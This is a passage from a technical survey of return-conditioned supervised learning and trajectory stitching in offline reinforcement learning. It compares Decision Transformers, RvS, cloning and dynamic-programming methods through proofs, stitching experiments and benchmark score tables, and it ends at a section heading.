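Ghugare and colleagues use the crossing to explain why stitching is hard for supervised learning in general. Suppose each recorded run comes from one of several policies, drawn at random at the start. The records do not say which one. Let $\beta_h$ be the policy of source $h$, and let $p(h \mid s)$ be the probability that a run passing through state $s$ came from that source. One can merge the sources into a single policy that depends only on the state:

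$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_h \beta_h(a \mid s)\, p(h \mid s)$$

Plain behavior cloning learns this merged policy. According to a classic result, the policy visits each state as often overall as the two sources did together, but its runs differ from the recorded ones. At Crossing, it goes up or right with equal probability, so half of its runs from Bottom end at Right, while no recorded run from Bottom does. The pair "start at Bottom, reach Right" is therefore missing from the training examples, however many runs the two sources record.

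The usual guarantees of supervised learning apply to test cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Here, the test cases combine familiar parts in ways that the training distribution never produces. Ghugare and colleagues call success on them *combinatorial generalization*. They measure it as the difference in a model's performance between start-goal pairs that the merged policy would produce and pairs from the separate sources.

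They also describe a series of policies between these extremes. A recorded run follows one source to the end. A run with one switch follows a source for a while, then draws a new one. The merged policy in effect draws a new source at every step. Allowing another switch keeps every earlier goal reachable and may add new ones. Going from Bottom to Right takes one switch.

The same reasoning applies to returns. If the two processes in the three-state example supply equal numbers of runs, two thirds of the runs that reach $s_2$ come from process 2, because process 1 gets there only half the time. The merged policy that plain imitation learns therefore takes the good action in $s_2$ with probability ⅔. Starting from $s_0$, it earns 1 with probability ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, whereas RCSL with the only available command, 0, earns nothing. Labeling each run with its outcome makes the model worse at combining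 runs here, because it separates the good endings from the runs that began in $s_0$.

### When the ceiling reaches the best stitched return

These failures are compatible with the proof that RCSL can be optimal in a deterministic world. Suppose a single policy that depends only on the state produced all the data. Any stitched path consists of moves that this policy sometimes makes, and the probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities of its moves:

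$$P(\text{path} \mid s_1) = \prod_t \beta(a_t \mid s_t) > 0$$

With unlimited data, the policy will eventually produce the entire path in one run, if runs are long enough to contain it. The best recorded return then equals the best stitched return. A user who commands that return gets the same result as dynamic programming, which is also limited to recorded moves. The randomizing robot in the maze is an example.

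In the three-state example, data from the merged policy would contain runs from $s_0$ that earn 1. A model commanded to earn 1 would then choose "go to $s_2$" with probability ½ × ⅔ ÷ ⅓ = 1, followed by the good action. In both of the worlds built by Zhou and colleagues, a policy that chose L or R by coin flip at each step would produce the optimal run a quarter of the time. Runs labeled 2 would then start with R in World 1 and with L in World 2, so the training sets would no longer match.

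The gap between RCSL and dynamic programming in a deterministic world therefore has two main causes, limited data and mixed data. Ghugare and colleagues make a related distinction among the abilities people call stitching. One is finding a good path that is rare in the data without needing many examples of it. Another is finding a path that the policies that collected the data would never produce, even in unlimited data. A third is evaluating and improving on policies other than those that collected the data.

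With limited data, RCSL can do much worse than dynamic programming even with a single policy, as in the four-state example, where RCSL needed billions of runs and dynamic programming a few hundred. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) analyzed a simpler version of this comparison, estimating the value of each state in a finite Markov chain. They compared temporal difference learning, which makes the estimates at successive steps consistent with one another, to fitting the observed long-term rewards directly. Temporal difference learning reduced the squared error enormously or not at all, depending on the structure of the problem.

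More data cannot fix the problem of mixed sources. A single person can also act as several sources, for instance by following different plans on different days, because their choice at a crossing then depends on something other than the state. Short recordings cause a similar problem, since a path longer than any recording can never appear whole. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems for models that predict which states an agent will reach later. Such a model could learn the merged policy's future states from infinitely long runs of that policy, but from short runs of several policies it learns only a mixture of their separate futures.

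### What the proofs leave open

Some papers state the limit too strongly. Liu and colleagues write that Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed RCSL to be "unable to outperform the behavior policy". The appendix by Brandfonbrener and colleagues contains a similar remark, but their results contradict the literal claim. In a deterministic world, commanding a recorded return above the behavior policy's average from the same starting state is enough to beat that policy. The model beat it even in the example with two gambles, where lucky outcomes misled the model. The claim is true only in special cases, such as the three-state example, where every run from $s_0$ earned the same return.

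The ceiling at the best recorded return applies only to commands found in the data. For other commands, the proofs show only that a method fails in some world with some dataset. They don't establish how often a network would succeed on a dataset of, say, a walking robot, where nearby states resemble each other.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, found that networks can sometimes stitch without dynamic programming. They trained agents to carry boxes to targets on a small grid. Some agents used temporal difference learning, and others used Monte Carlo methods, which learn from what actually followed in each run, much as RCSL does. In one test, the agents trained on tasks where one of three boxes was already in place, and then had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo agents did nearly as well on the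 new task as on the training tasks, and larger networks narrowed the remaining gap for both kinds of method.

In another test, which was closer to the crossing, the agents learned to move boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, the temporal difference agent was almost perfect, while the Monte Carlo agents did far worse than in training. With four boxes, the temporal difference agent failed every time too, partly because it left some boxes behind and ended up in arrangements it had never seen. All of these agents collected their own data and chose actions by estimated value, so the results are only indirect evidence about RCSL.

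## Experiments built to test stitching

The stitching proofs cover worlds with only a few states, and their assumptions exclude some ways a network might generalize in a larger world. To test whether networks stitch in practice, researchers have built datasets in which no recorded run completes the task, but the runs together contain every piece of a solution. A model that succeeds on such data must have joined pieces from different runs. These datasets are hard to make, and one popular collection turned out to contain complete solutions.

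### A goal inside a ring of penalties

Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point that moves around a plane with a goal region in the middle. The training data were 100 runs of 400 steps each, generated by a random walk that drifted toward the top right. They trained six methods on these runs: plain behavior cloning, percentile behavior cloning, RvS, the Decision Transformer, and two dynamic programming methods, TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning (IQL). TD3+BC has an imitation term that keeps it near the recorded actions, and IQL tends to train more stably.

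The test had three versions, with different rewards:

- *Ring of fire.* Each step inside the goal earns 1 point, each step in a band around it costs 1 point, and all other steps earn nothing.
- *Sparse.* Each step inside the goal earns 1 point, and there is no penalty.
- *Dense.* Steps inside the goal earn 1 point, and steps outside it earn less the farther away they are.

None of these versions strictly requires stitching, since a single lucky run could go straight to the goal and stay there. They recreate the four-state example in a continuous world, where good runs are possible but extremely rare. In the ring of fire, the band covers more area than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal has probably lost more points than it gained. Neither RvS nor the Decision Transformer achieved a positive return. The highest-scoring runs in such data may well be the ones that never went near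 the middle. If so, commanding a high return steers the model away from the goal.

The sparse version was also difficult for the RCSL methods, but less so. Every run with a positive return must have visited the goal, so the label carries some information about where the goal is. With the dense reward, both methods did well, though IQL did better. TD3+BC struggled because the runs did not cover the whole plane and its training could become unstable.

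A badly chosen command does not explain the failures. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried RvS with commands of 80%, 100% and 120% of the maximum return, and the Decision Transformer with six commands from 0 to 300. They tested each setting in the environment and reported the best result, which a user with only the recorded data could not do.

### Two legs of a route around a wall

The same authors then built two datasets that do require stitching. They added a wall to the plane, which limits the ways to reach the goal, and kept the sparse reward. In *stitch-easy*, some runs begin in the starting region and move up, past the point where they could turn toward the goal. Others begin on the left side and move to the goal. The test begins in the starting region, and no recorded run that began there earned a point. The model has to follow the first kind of run upward and then switch to the second.

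RvS did almost as well as the dynamic programming methods and better than percentile behavior cloning. The Decision Transformer failed completely. Its input includes the path so far, and every recorded run that began with that path continued to the top of the plane, so the model did the same. RvS receives only the current position, so at the crossing its input was the same as that of a run from the left.

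The *stitch-hard* dataset adds a third kind of run, which begins in the starting region and goes right, making right the most common action there. RvS also failed on this dataset, doing no better than percentile behavior cloning. TD3+BC struggled too. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect the cause was a mix of unstable training and the method's imitation term, which pulls the model toward the distracting runs.

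The two results suggest that the command did little to start RvS in the right direction on stitch-easy. A positive return was an unfamiliar input in the starting region, so the network fell back on the most common recorded action, which is roughly how Zhou and colleagues assume a network treats an unseen command. That action led to the crossing, the only place where the command could have any effect, because some recorded runs through it had earned points and others had not. RvS still exceeded the best recorded return from its starting region, which was zero, but only because the most common action happened to lead the right way.

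These were small experiments, with three training runs per method and 40,000 recorded steps per dataset. A Decision Transformer might need far more data to learn that the first half of a trajectory does not always determine the second.

### Mazes divided into regions

Larger tests seemed to favor supervised learning at first. Emmons and colleagues tested goal-conditioned RvS, which receives a goal instead of a return. They used ant mazes, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks to a target, and kitchen tasks for a robot arm. Both come from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and researchers regarded them as tests of stitching. Goal-conditioned RvS did as well as earlier dynamic programming methods. This surprised Emmons and colleagues, who speculated that a goal's location helps the network generalize in a way that a bare return does not.

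Ghugare and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the mazes. In D4RL, the robot that collected the data started in one region and walked to goals in a few others, and the test starts and goals come from similar regions. The start and goal in most test pairs therefore appear together in the training data, so a model can succeed without stitching. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) still describes the D4RL ant mazes as lacking any complete run from the start to the desired goal. Ghugare and colleagues' account seems more reliable because it rests on an analysis of which pairs the data contain.

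They collected new data in the same mazes with two changes. Each behavior policy stayed in its own region of the maze, and neighboring regions overlapped only slightly. The policies also walked between random points within their regions. In the top row of D4RL's U-shaped maze, the recorded robot always moves right, so a model could learn the correct direction from its position alone and ignore the goal. The new data include movement in both directions, which removes the kind of shortcut that let some Decision Transformers succeed in the five-state crossing.

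There were six datasets of a million steps each, covering three maze sizes for a rolling ball and the same three for the ant. The test pairs had a start in one region and a goal in another. RvS and the Decision Transformer, which Ghugare and colleagues also conditioned on goals, both struggled. For the ball, Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, give these success rates:

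| Method | U-shaped maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| RvS | 17% | 1% | 3% |
| Decision Diffuser, which generates a whole plan at once | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Luo and colleagues' method, which generates short overlapping pieces | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores in the bottom row show that the data contain everything needed to solve the mazes, but RvS could not combine segments of different trajectories to do so.

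Limited data might have caused the Decision Transformer's failure on stitch-easy, but its success on the ball mazes rose only a little when Ghugare and colleagues trained it on ten million steps instead of one million. Adding layers to the network had no effect. This fits their argument that a lack of data doesn't cause the missing pairs.

They also built one test with returns, which bears most directly on whether a model can beat its data. The agent sees a room with two keys from a first-person view and earns 1 point for each key it collects. One behavior policy always collected one key and a second always collected the other, so the best recorded return is 1 and the best stitched return is 2. At test time, they commanded a return of 2. RvS did better once they added training examples that pair an action with an outcome from a different run, so ordinary RvS did not reliably collect both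 keys. This small test supports the prediction that commanding a return above the best recorded one is not enough to produce stitching.

### Longer routes from shorter pieces

A larger test is somewhat more favorable to supervised learning. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) assembled 85 datasets for *OGBench*, a benchmark for learning to reach goals, and designed several of them for stitching. In their *stitch* mazes, every recorded run covers at most four cells, and a model may have to join up to eight runs to reach a test goal. They call this *goal stitching*, because each run may already be a good route to somewhere and only has to be joined to others. If reaching the test goal earns 1 point, every recorded run from the test start has a return of 0, and a model's average return equals its success rate.

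Their simplest method, goal-conditioned behavioral cloning (GCBC), is the goal-reaching counterpart of RCSL. It learns to predict the recorded action from the present state and the goal. They compared it to five methods that estimate values:

- *CRL* learns from complete recorded runs how likely an action is to lead to a goal, without backups.
- *GCIVL* and *GCIQL* are goal-reaching versions of implicit Q-learning.
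- *QRL* learns distances between states that obey the triangle inequality, so a route from A to C can never be longer than a route from A to B plus one from B to C.
- *HIQL* uses its value estimates to train two policies, one that picks a nearby subgoal and one that moves to it.

The table gives success rates in percent over five test goals, averaged over eight training runs.

| Stitch dataset | GCBC | CRL | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | HIQL |
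|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium maze | 23 | 0 | 70 | 21 | 80 | 74 |
| Point, large maze | 7 | 0 | 12 | 31 | 84 | 13 |
| Point, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Ant, medium maze | 45 | 53 | 44 | 29 | 59 | 94 |
| Ant, large maze | 3 | 11 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 67 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 29 | 36 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 88 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 28 |
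| Ant with a ball, open arena | 24 | 1 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 15 |

Imitation clearly stitched in the medium mazes, reaching the goal 23% to 45% of the time even though the recorded runs were much too short to cover these routes. In the ball task, where the ant must combine runs of walking with runs of dribbling, it was the best of the six methods. It did even better when the ant had to navigate from camera images, scoring 67% in the medium maze and 24% in the large one, while GCIVL, GCIQL and QRL all scored 6% or less.

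As routes got longer, the success rate of imitation from ordinary state readings fell to between 3% and 7% in the large mazes and to zero in the giant ones. A network that generalizes well enough to join two or three pieces may not be able to join eight. Most value methods also fell close to zero in the giant mazes, so they don't stitch reliably either. The exception was QRL controlling the point, which has the smallest and simplest state of the three bodies.

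Park and colleagues suggest comparing each stitch dataset to its *navigate* counterpart, in which long runs wander through the whole maze. For the ant in the large maze, HIQL fell from 91% on the navigate data to 67% on the stitch data, while CRL fell from 83% to 11%. Park and colleagues conclude that methods that estimate the optimal value are better at stitching than methods like CRL, which estimate the value of the recorded behavior. Imitation fell from 24% to 3% in the same maze. In the medium maze, however, it rose from 29% to 45% for the ant, and it also rose for the point and the humanoid. One likely reason is that stitch runs are better examples, because each heads directly for a single nearby goal. A navigate run visits one random goal after another, so its path from one state to a much later one is often a long detour. The comparison therefore reflects both the need for stitching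 and the quality of the examples.

A third kind of data resembles the random walk in the ring-of-fire test. In the *explore* mazes, the ant changes direction at random every ten steps. Imitation succeeded 2% of the time in the medium maze and never in the large one. HIQL's success rates were 37% and 4%, and GCIVL's were 19% and 10%.

Value methods struggled with randomness in one test. Park and colleagues added teleporters to a large maze, each of which sends the agent to one of three exits at random, including a dead end. For the point agent trained on the stitch data, QRL's success rate fell from 84% without teleporters to 9% with them, while goal-conditioned imitation reached 31% with them. They attribute such drops to optimistic value estimates, which make the method plan as if the teleporter will always send the agent to a good exit. RCSL has the same weakness when it conditions on a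 lucky return, but goal-conditioned imitation seems to suffer less from it in this maze.

Park and colleagues noticed that policies could sometimes stitch without training on the relevant start-goal pairs. In two of their robot-arm tasks, policies generally did better when their training goals came only from later in the same run, even though the tests required joining runs. The researchers call it unsatisfying that stitching here depends on the "seemingly 'magical' generalization capabilities of neural networks".

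### Larger networks in a box-moving world

Bortkiewicz and colleagues argue that any stitching in a large world depends on generalization. An ant crawling on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in an empty room almost never does. Likewise, recorded runs in most realistic tasks never pass through exactly the same state. Dynamic programming can still move value from one run to another, but only if the network gives similar values to similar states. Since dynamic programming already relies on generalization here, a network that generalizes well enough might be able to stitch without it.

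Their box-moving world is useful for testing this because its states are discrete, so they can check which ones the agent has seen. Three boxes on a 4 × 4 grid have 560 arrangements, and eight boxes on a 5 × 5 grid have more than a million. They distinguish two kinds of stitching. In *exact* stitching, one training run ends at a waypoint from which another run continues to the goal, as in the task with the diagonal quarters. In *generalized* stitching, the runs share no waypoint, as in the task where the agent has to move more boxes than it did in training.

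The Monte Carlo agents stitched well only in the generalized setting, where CRL did well with four boxes after training that required it to move only three. On the three-box task, only the Monte Carlo version of deep Q-learning clearly failed, probably because it explored badly.

The researchers enlarged the network that estimates values from two layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024. Results improved, and they concluded that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between temporal difference and Monte Carlo learning. Building in the triangle inequality, which may explain QRL's success in the point mazes, made results worse in the box world. They suggest that the constraint adds nothing there because every route is the same length in both directions.

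The conclusion about size is uncertain for two reasons. The larger network also had shortcut connections between layers and a different activation function, so size may not explain the whole improvement. The training data may also have included unintended examples of the test task. The agents chose their own moves, and nothing stopped them from picking up the box that was already in place. These methods learn from the arrangements a run reaches, so a run that moved all three boxes could have served as such an example.

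The agents also learned under different conditions from an RCSL model. They pursued goals rather than target returns, and they collected 500 million steps of their own experience, so an agent that overrated an action could try it and discover the error. The results for model size and Monte Carlo learning are less encouraging on fixed data. Extra layers did not help the Decision Transformer in Ghugare and colleagues' mazes, and CRL, which did well with the boxes, reached only 11% in OGBench's large ant maze and 0% in all three point mazes.

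The two bodies of evidence mostly test different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Small networks failed when the pieces met at a narrow crossing and the common behavior led elsewhere, as the proofs would suggest. Larger networks did better in an environment where the agent had already seen every state and only the pairing of start and goal was new. Bortkiewicz and colleagues tried larger networks only on the generalized test, not on the exact test, which is closer to the mazes where RvS and the Decision Transformer failed.

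## Scores on standard benchmarks

Most published scores for return-conditioned models come from two public collections of recorded behavior, D4RL and the Atari replay data. Both use a scale that runs from a random player to a skilled one, so a score doesn't compare a model with the best run in its training data.

### The datasets and their scale

D4RL's locomotion tasks use three simulated bodies called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, which earn reward for moving forward. Researchers usually report three datasets for each body:

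- *Medium* holds one million steps from a partly trained agent.
- *Medium-replay* holds everything such an agent did while it was learning, from its first attempts up to the medium level.
- *Medium-expert* holds medium data and an equal amount of data from an expert.

D4RL converts a return into a score with the formula

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

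Scores can exceed 100 because the expert's return is a reference point, not a maximum. D4RL also includes ant mazes, where a run earns 1 point for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, and simulated hand tasks, such as handling a pen.

The Atari data come from an agent learning to play video games. *Decision Transformer* used 1% of the data, or 500,000 steps per game, and scaled the scores so that 100 matches a professional player's score.

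### The first locomotion results

In 2021, *Decision Transformer* reported an average of 74.7 over the nine locomotion datasets. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the strongest dynamic programming method in the comparison, had 63.9, and plain behavior cloning had 46.4. (The cloning figure seems to include a fourth task by mistake, since the nine scores average 47.7.)

The lead over CQL disappeared when Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on a later version of the datasets, which fixes faults in the data, and its average rose to 80.6. The earlier CQL scores came from that method's original paper, which used the older version, and Emmons and colleagues said those scores were no longer comparable. The table gives averages over the three bodies, and its last three columns come from their paper.

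| Data | DT | CQL, as first published | Plain cloning | CQL, re-run | RvS | Cloning the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 61.4 | 60.5 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 57.8 | 58.1 |
| Medium-replay | 62.0 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 77.1 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| Medium-expert | 100.8 | 90.7 | 58.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 104.3 |
| All nine | 74.7 | 63.9 | 47.7 | 80.6 | 71.7 | 74.0 |

On the medium data, where one agent produced every run, the Decision Transformer did no better than behavior cloning. It beat cloning only on the datasets that mix good and bad runs, where discarding the bad runs before cloning works about as well.

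### Cloning the best runs

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen and colleagues introduced percentile behavior cloning to test whether their model was in effect imitating a subset of the data. On eight medium and medium-replay datasets, including some from a fourth task called Reacher, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1. Cloning the top 10% of the data averaged 56.7, compared with 52.7 for the top 25% and 39.5 for all the data.

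The individual results vary more than the averages. On Hopper's medium-replay data the Decision Transformer scored 82.7 against 70.6 for the top 10%, while on Reacher's it scored 18.0 against 33.1. Chen and colleagues point out that a user may find it easier to name a desired return than to pick the right percentile. This practical advantage doesn't affect how high the model can score.

The Atari results are better for return conditioning:

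| Game | DT | CQL | Cloning the top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.1 | 104.2 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The Decision Transformer beat percentile cloning at every percentile tested on Breakout, Pong and Seaquest. In all four games, cloning worked best with the full data, probably because a tenth of the 500,000 steps is too little to learn a video game from images. These results fit Brandfonbrener and colleagues' prediction that RCSL, which trains on every run in the data, would have an advantage over percentile cloning. But the evidence is thin, with three training runs per game and a standard deviation of 97.5 in the Breakout scores.

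Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) found in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that training on five times as much data multiplied the Decision Transformer's average Atari score by 2.5. Enlarging the network without adding data had no effect or made the results slightly worse.

### What matters in RvS

The RvS scores show that return conditioning does not need a transformer. Emmons and colleagues came within about three points of the Decision Transformer on locomotion with their two-layer network, after careful tuning. Three choices mattered:

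- *Network size.* They used 1,024 units per layer, more than is usual in reinforcement learning, since the network has to represent poor behavior as well as good.
- *Regularization.* Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting, helped on a small set of human kitchen demonstrations and hurt on Hopper's large medium-expert dataset.
- *The label.* On the ant mazes, conditioning on a goal location gave an average of 53.5, while conditioning on the return gave 25.6. On the kitchen tasks the averages were 54.0 and 1.0.

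A user cannot easily choose these settings from the recorded data alone. On the kitchen tasks, settings with nearly the same prediction error on held-out data differed in return by a factor of up to 1.4.

In the ant mazes, trained networks also fall short of the theory. By the Bayes formula, conditioning on a return of 1 should be equivalent to cloning the successful runs. In one medium-sized maze, cloning those runs succeeded 42.1% of the time, compared with 4.5% for return-conditioned RvS and 1.0% for the Decision Transformer, so the networks apparently made little use of the return labels that marked the successful runs.

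### When dynamic programming does better

Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran six methods on a selection of D4RL datasets, tried four settings for each method, and reported the best result. The dynamic programming methods TD3+BC and IQL scored highest on most of the datasets, by the widest margin on the ant mazes. The main exception was a dataset of 25 human demonstrations of the pen task, which are good but cover few situations. Return-conditioned supervised learning did well there, and the Decision Transformer beat IQL. The dynamic programming methods did well again on a dataset of 5,000 expert pen runs.

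Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, give a theoretical account of such differences. They assume that no run can earn more than 1 point. Let $H$ be the effective length of a run, $|S|$ the number of states and $N$ the size of the dataset. A coefficient $C^*$ measures how badly the data match the optimal policy, with $C^* = 1$ for data from that policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they bound the shortfall from the optimum as follows:

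$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N} \qquad\quad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

A clone copies the faults of its data, so the first term for cloning does not contain $N$ and more data cannot remove it. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink as $N$ grows. With perfect expert data, the first cloning term disappears, and no method can improve on cloning in the worst case.

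Two conditions favor offline reinforcement learning even when the data are good. First, in many tasks the exact action matters only in a few critical states, such as a narrow doorway, and rewards help a learner find out that several actions work in the other states. Second, the data may come from a noisy expert and cover the optimal route and some of its surroundings. The bound for offline reinforcement learning then grows with $\sqrt{H}$, while the bound for cloning expert data grows with $H$. Percentile cloning can lower $C^*$ by discarding poor runs, but its bound still grows with $H$ and it has less data to learn from. RCSL and percentile cloning have similar guarantees, so RCSL probably has the same weakness, although Kumar and colleagues did not test a return-conditioned model.

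Tests of the theory in 10 × 10 grid worlds scored each method as a fraction of the known optimal policy's return. Cloning did best on expert data, but offline reinforcement learning did much better when the starting positions changed or random runs diluted the data. In three simulated robot-arm tasks, conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method, succeeded 86%, 90% and 92% of the time when trained on noisy data, while cloning an equal amount of expert data succeeded 15%, 17% and 33% of the time. Without careful tuning, CQL often did no better than cloning on expert data.

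### Sparse rewards and human demonstrations

Bhargava and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer, CQL and plain behavior cloning while varying the data. With the usual rewards on D4RL locomotion, CQL averaged 83.6 and the Decision Transformer 77.5. When they moved each run's whole reward to its last step, CQL fell to 40.8, while the Decision Transformer stayed at 76.6. With the delayed reward, CQL had to carry value backward over hundreds of steps, whereas the Decision Transformer received the return label directly at every step.

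The test is somewhat unfair to CQL because the reward at the last step now depends on the entire run, and a method that sees only the current state cannot predict it. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that the change may break the assumption that rewards depend only on the current state and action.

Plain behavior cloning did best on human demonstrations of robot-arm tasks. When the demonstrations came from skilled operators, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 83% for the Decision Transformer and 46% for CQL. With the least skilled operators, the success rates were 60%, 52% and 6%. The reward in these data comes at the end and is the same for every successful run, so the return label probably gave the Decision Transformer little useful information.

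When Bhargava and colleagues added progressively worse runs to the training data, CQL's performance sometimes dropped, but the Decision Transformer's never did. However, CQL reached its best score with the top 5% of the data, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%.

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the sparse-reward tests and added a baseline the earlier tests lacked, cloning only the good runs. On the modified locomotion data, cloning the top 10% of runs averaged 78.2 against the Decision Transformer's 75.4, and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. The cloning model had about half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time. The gap in average score is smaller than the spread between training runs, so the results support a tie at least as well as a win for cloning. Either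 way, the Decision Transformer's advantage with sparse rewards is only over CQL and plain cloning.

Omori and colleagues also trained a Decision Transformer on only the top 10% of runs, and its average score fell to 72.9. Including the poorer runs therefore seems to help, but not enough for the model to beat the simpler method.

### Long tasks and a billion steps

In principle, dynamic programming can reach the best stitched return, but in long tasks it often falls far short. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested four standard methods, three value-based and one a form of cloning, on four of the hardest robot tasks from OGBench. They generated up to a billion steps of data for each task, about a thousand times the usual amount. They also removed test goals that might require generalizing beyond the data, and confirmed that the methods could solve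 versions of the same tasks with fewer objects. All four methods failed completely at the hardest task, which involves rearranging eight cubes. Networks of up to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

To isolate the cause, Park and colleagues built a *combination lock*, a chain of up to 4,096 states with two actions each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. The correct value of every action is known, so they could measure the errors in the learned values. They compared ordinary Q-learning, which backs up value one step at a time, with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before each backup. Both fitted their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version had much larger errors in its values. The errors grew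 with distance from the end, a sign that they build up over a long chain of backups.

Longer backups make Q-learning more like RCSL. A 64-step backup evaluates the recorded actions within each stretch, good or bad, so it stitches less freely but passes on fewer errors. Park and colleagues found that longer backups greatly improved several results, as did splitting the policy into one network that picks subgoals and another that reaches them. Their method, SHARSA, combines the two ideas and was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all. They note that it assumes the recorded behavior is nearly optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can discard information that no algorithm can recover, and lists cases where doing so is unsafe in principle.

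### Scores in 2026

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports recent scores for the Decision Transformer and its descendants. The paper's own variant, SlimDT, removes the return from the input sequence and merges it into each state's representation, which shortens the sequence by a third.

| Method | Locomotion, nine datasets | Hand tasks, six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 52.6 | 17.5 |
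| CQL | 80.6 | 15.6 |
| IQL | 77.0 | 19.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 32.2 |
| SlimDT | 82.6 | 53.1 |
| DHi, a descendant without attention layers | 83.3 | 50.1 |

The best return-conditioned models now lead CQL by two or three points on locomotion, which is less than the difference between published runs of CQL. The Decision Transformer's average rose from 74.7 to 76.2 only because one of its nine scores, Walker on medium-replay data, rose from 66.6 in 2021 to 79.4. The Decision Transformer's descendants have a much clearer lead on the hand tasks, where the data come from a few human demonstrations or partly from policies trained to imitate them. This fits the earlier result with 25 pen demonstrations.

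### The missing best recorded return

None of these locomotion tables lists the best recorded return, so they don't show directly whether any model exceeded it. On tasks where a run either succeeds or fails, one recorded success makes the best return 100%. The next table covers two robot-arm datasets and the medium ant maze. The averages for the arm data assume that the 244 of 1,500 runs and 716 of 3,900 runs listed by Omori and colleagues are the successes. The Decision Transformer's scores on the arm tasks come from Bhargava and colleagues, and the ant-maze scores come from Emmons and colleagues.

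| Dataset | Average of the data | Best recorded return | Plain cloning | Cloning successful runs | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 16% | 100% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Moving a can | 18% | 100% | 45% | 84% | 83% |
| Ant maze, medium | Not listed | 100% | 0% | 42% | 1% |

On the arm tasks, the Decision Transformer scored about five times the data average but below the best recorded return, which it could not have exceeded because a run can earn at most one success. A fairer test on such tasks would count successes from starting positions where every recorded run had failed.

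The locomotion scores give only indirect evidence of whether a model exceeded the best behavior in its data. On the medium-expert data, the Decision Transformer scored 107.6 with Hopper and 108.1 with Walker. Although these scores appear better than expert, cloning the top 10% of the same data scored 110.9 and 109.0, so the data very probably contain runs at least as good as the Decision Transformer's. On Hopper's medium-replay data, the Decision Transformer originally scored 82.7, and its 12-point lead over cloning might have come from stitching. However, cloning the top 10% scored 93.5 in sparse-reward tests by Omori and colleagues.

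The clearest sign of a model exceeding the best episode in its training data comes from CQL, which is not return-conditioned, trained on data from a random policy. In experiments by Emmons and colleagues on HalfCheetah's random dataset, CQL scored 18.6, compared with 3.9 for RvS, 2.2 for the Decision Transformer and 2.0 for cloning the top 10% of episodes. A random policy is very unlikely to run well by chance for a whole episode, so CQL probably exceeded every episode in the dataset. The return-conditioned models stayed close to the level of the data.

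## Commanding a return higher than any in the data

Users of return-conditioned models often command a higher return than any in the data. Wang and colleagues say it is general practice to set a Decision Transformer's first command above the maximum theoretical return. In the maze, where the best recorded return is 5 and the optimum is 9, that means a command of 10 or more.

The Bayes formula is undefined for a commanded return higher than any in the data, and training doesn't determine the model's response either. The loss sums errors on recorded examples, none of which has the label 10, so two networks that fit the data equally well can respond differently to a command of 10. Rawat calls a command far above the data "an extrapolation request" that the training objective doesn't constrain.

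A network might respond in at least four ways:

- *It ignores the increase.* Past some point, a larger number no longer changes the output. A command of 10 in the maze then produces Run 2, which earns 5.
- *It falls back on common behavior.* The network acts as if it had no command. In S, it would go to A, P or B a third of the time each.
- *It continues a trend.* If longer strides went with higher returns throughout the records of a walking robot, the network may output strides longer than any recorded one.
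- *It breaks down.* The output suits no purpose, and the return collapses.

Most users hope for the third response. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw the second from RvS in their walled plane.

### The first command sweep and its units

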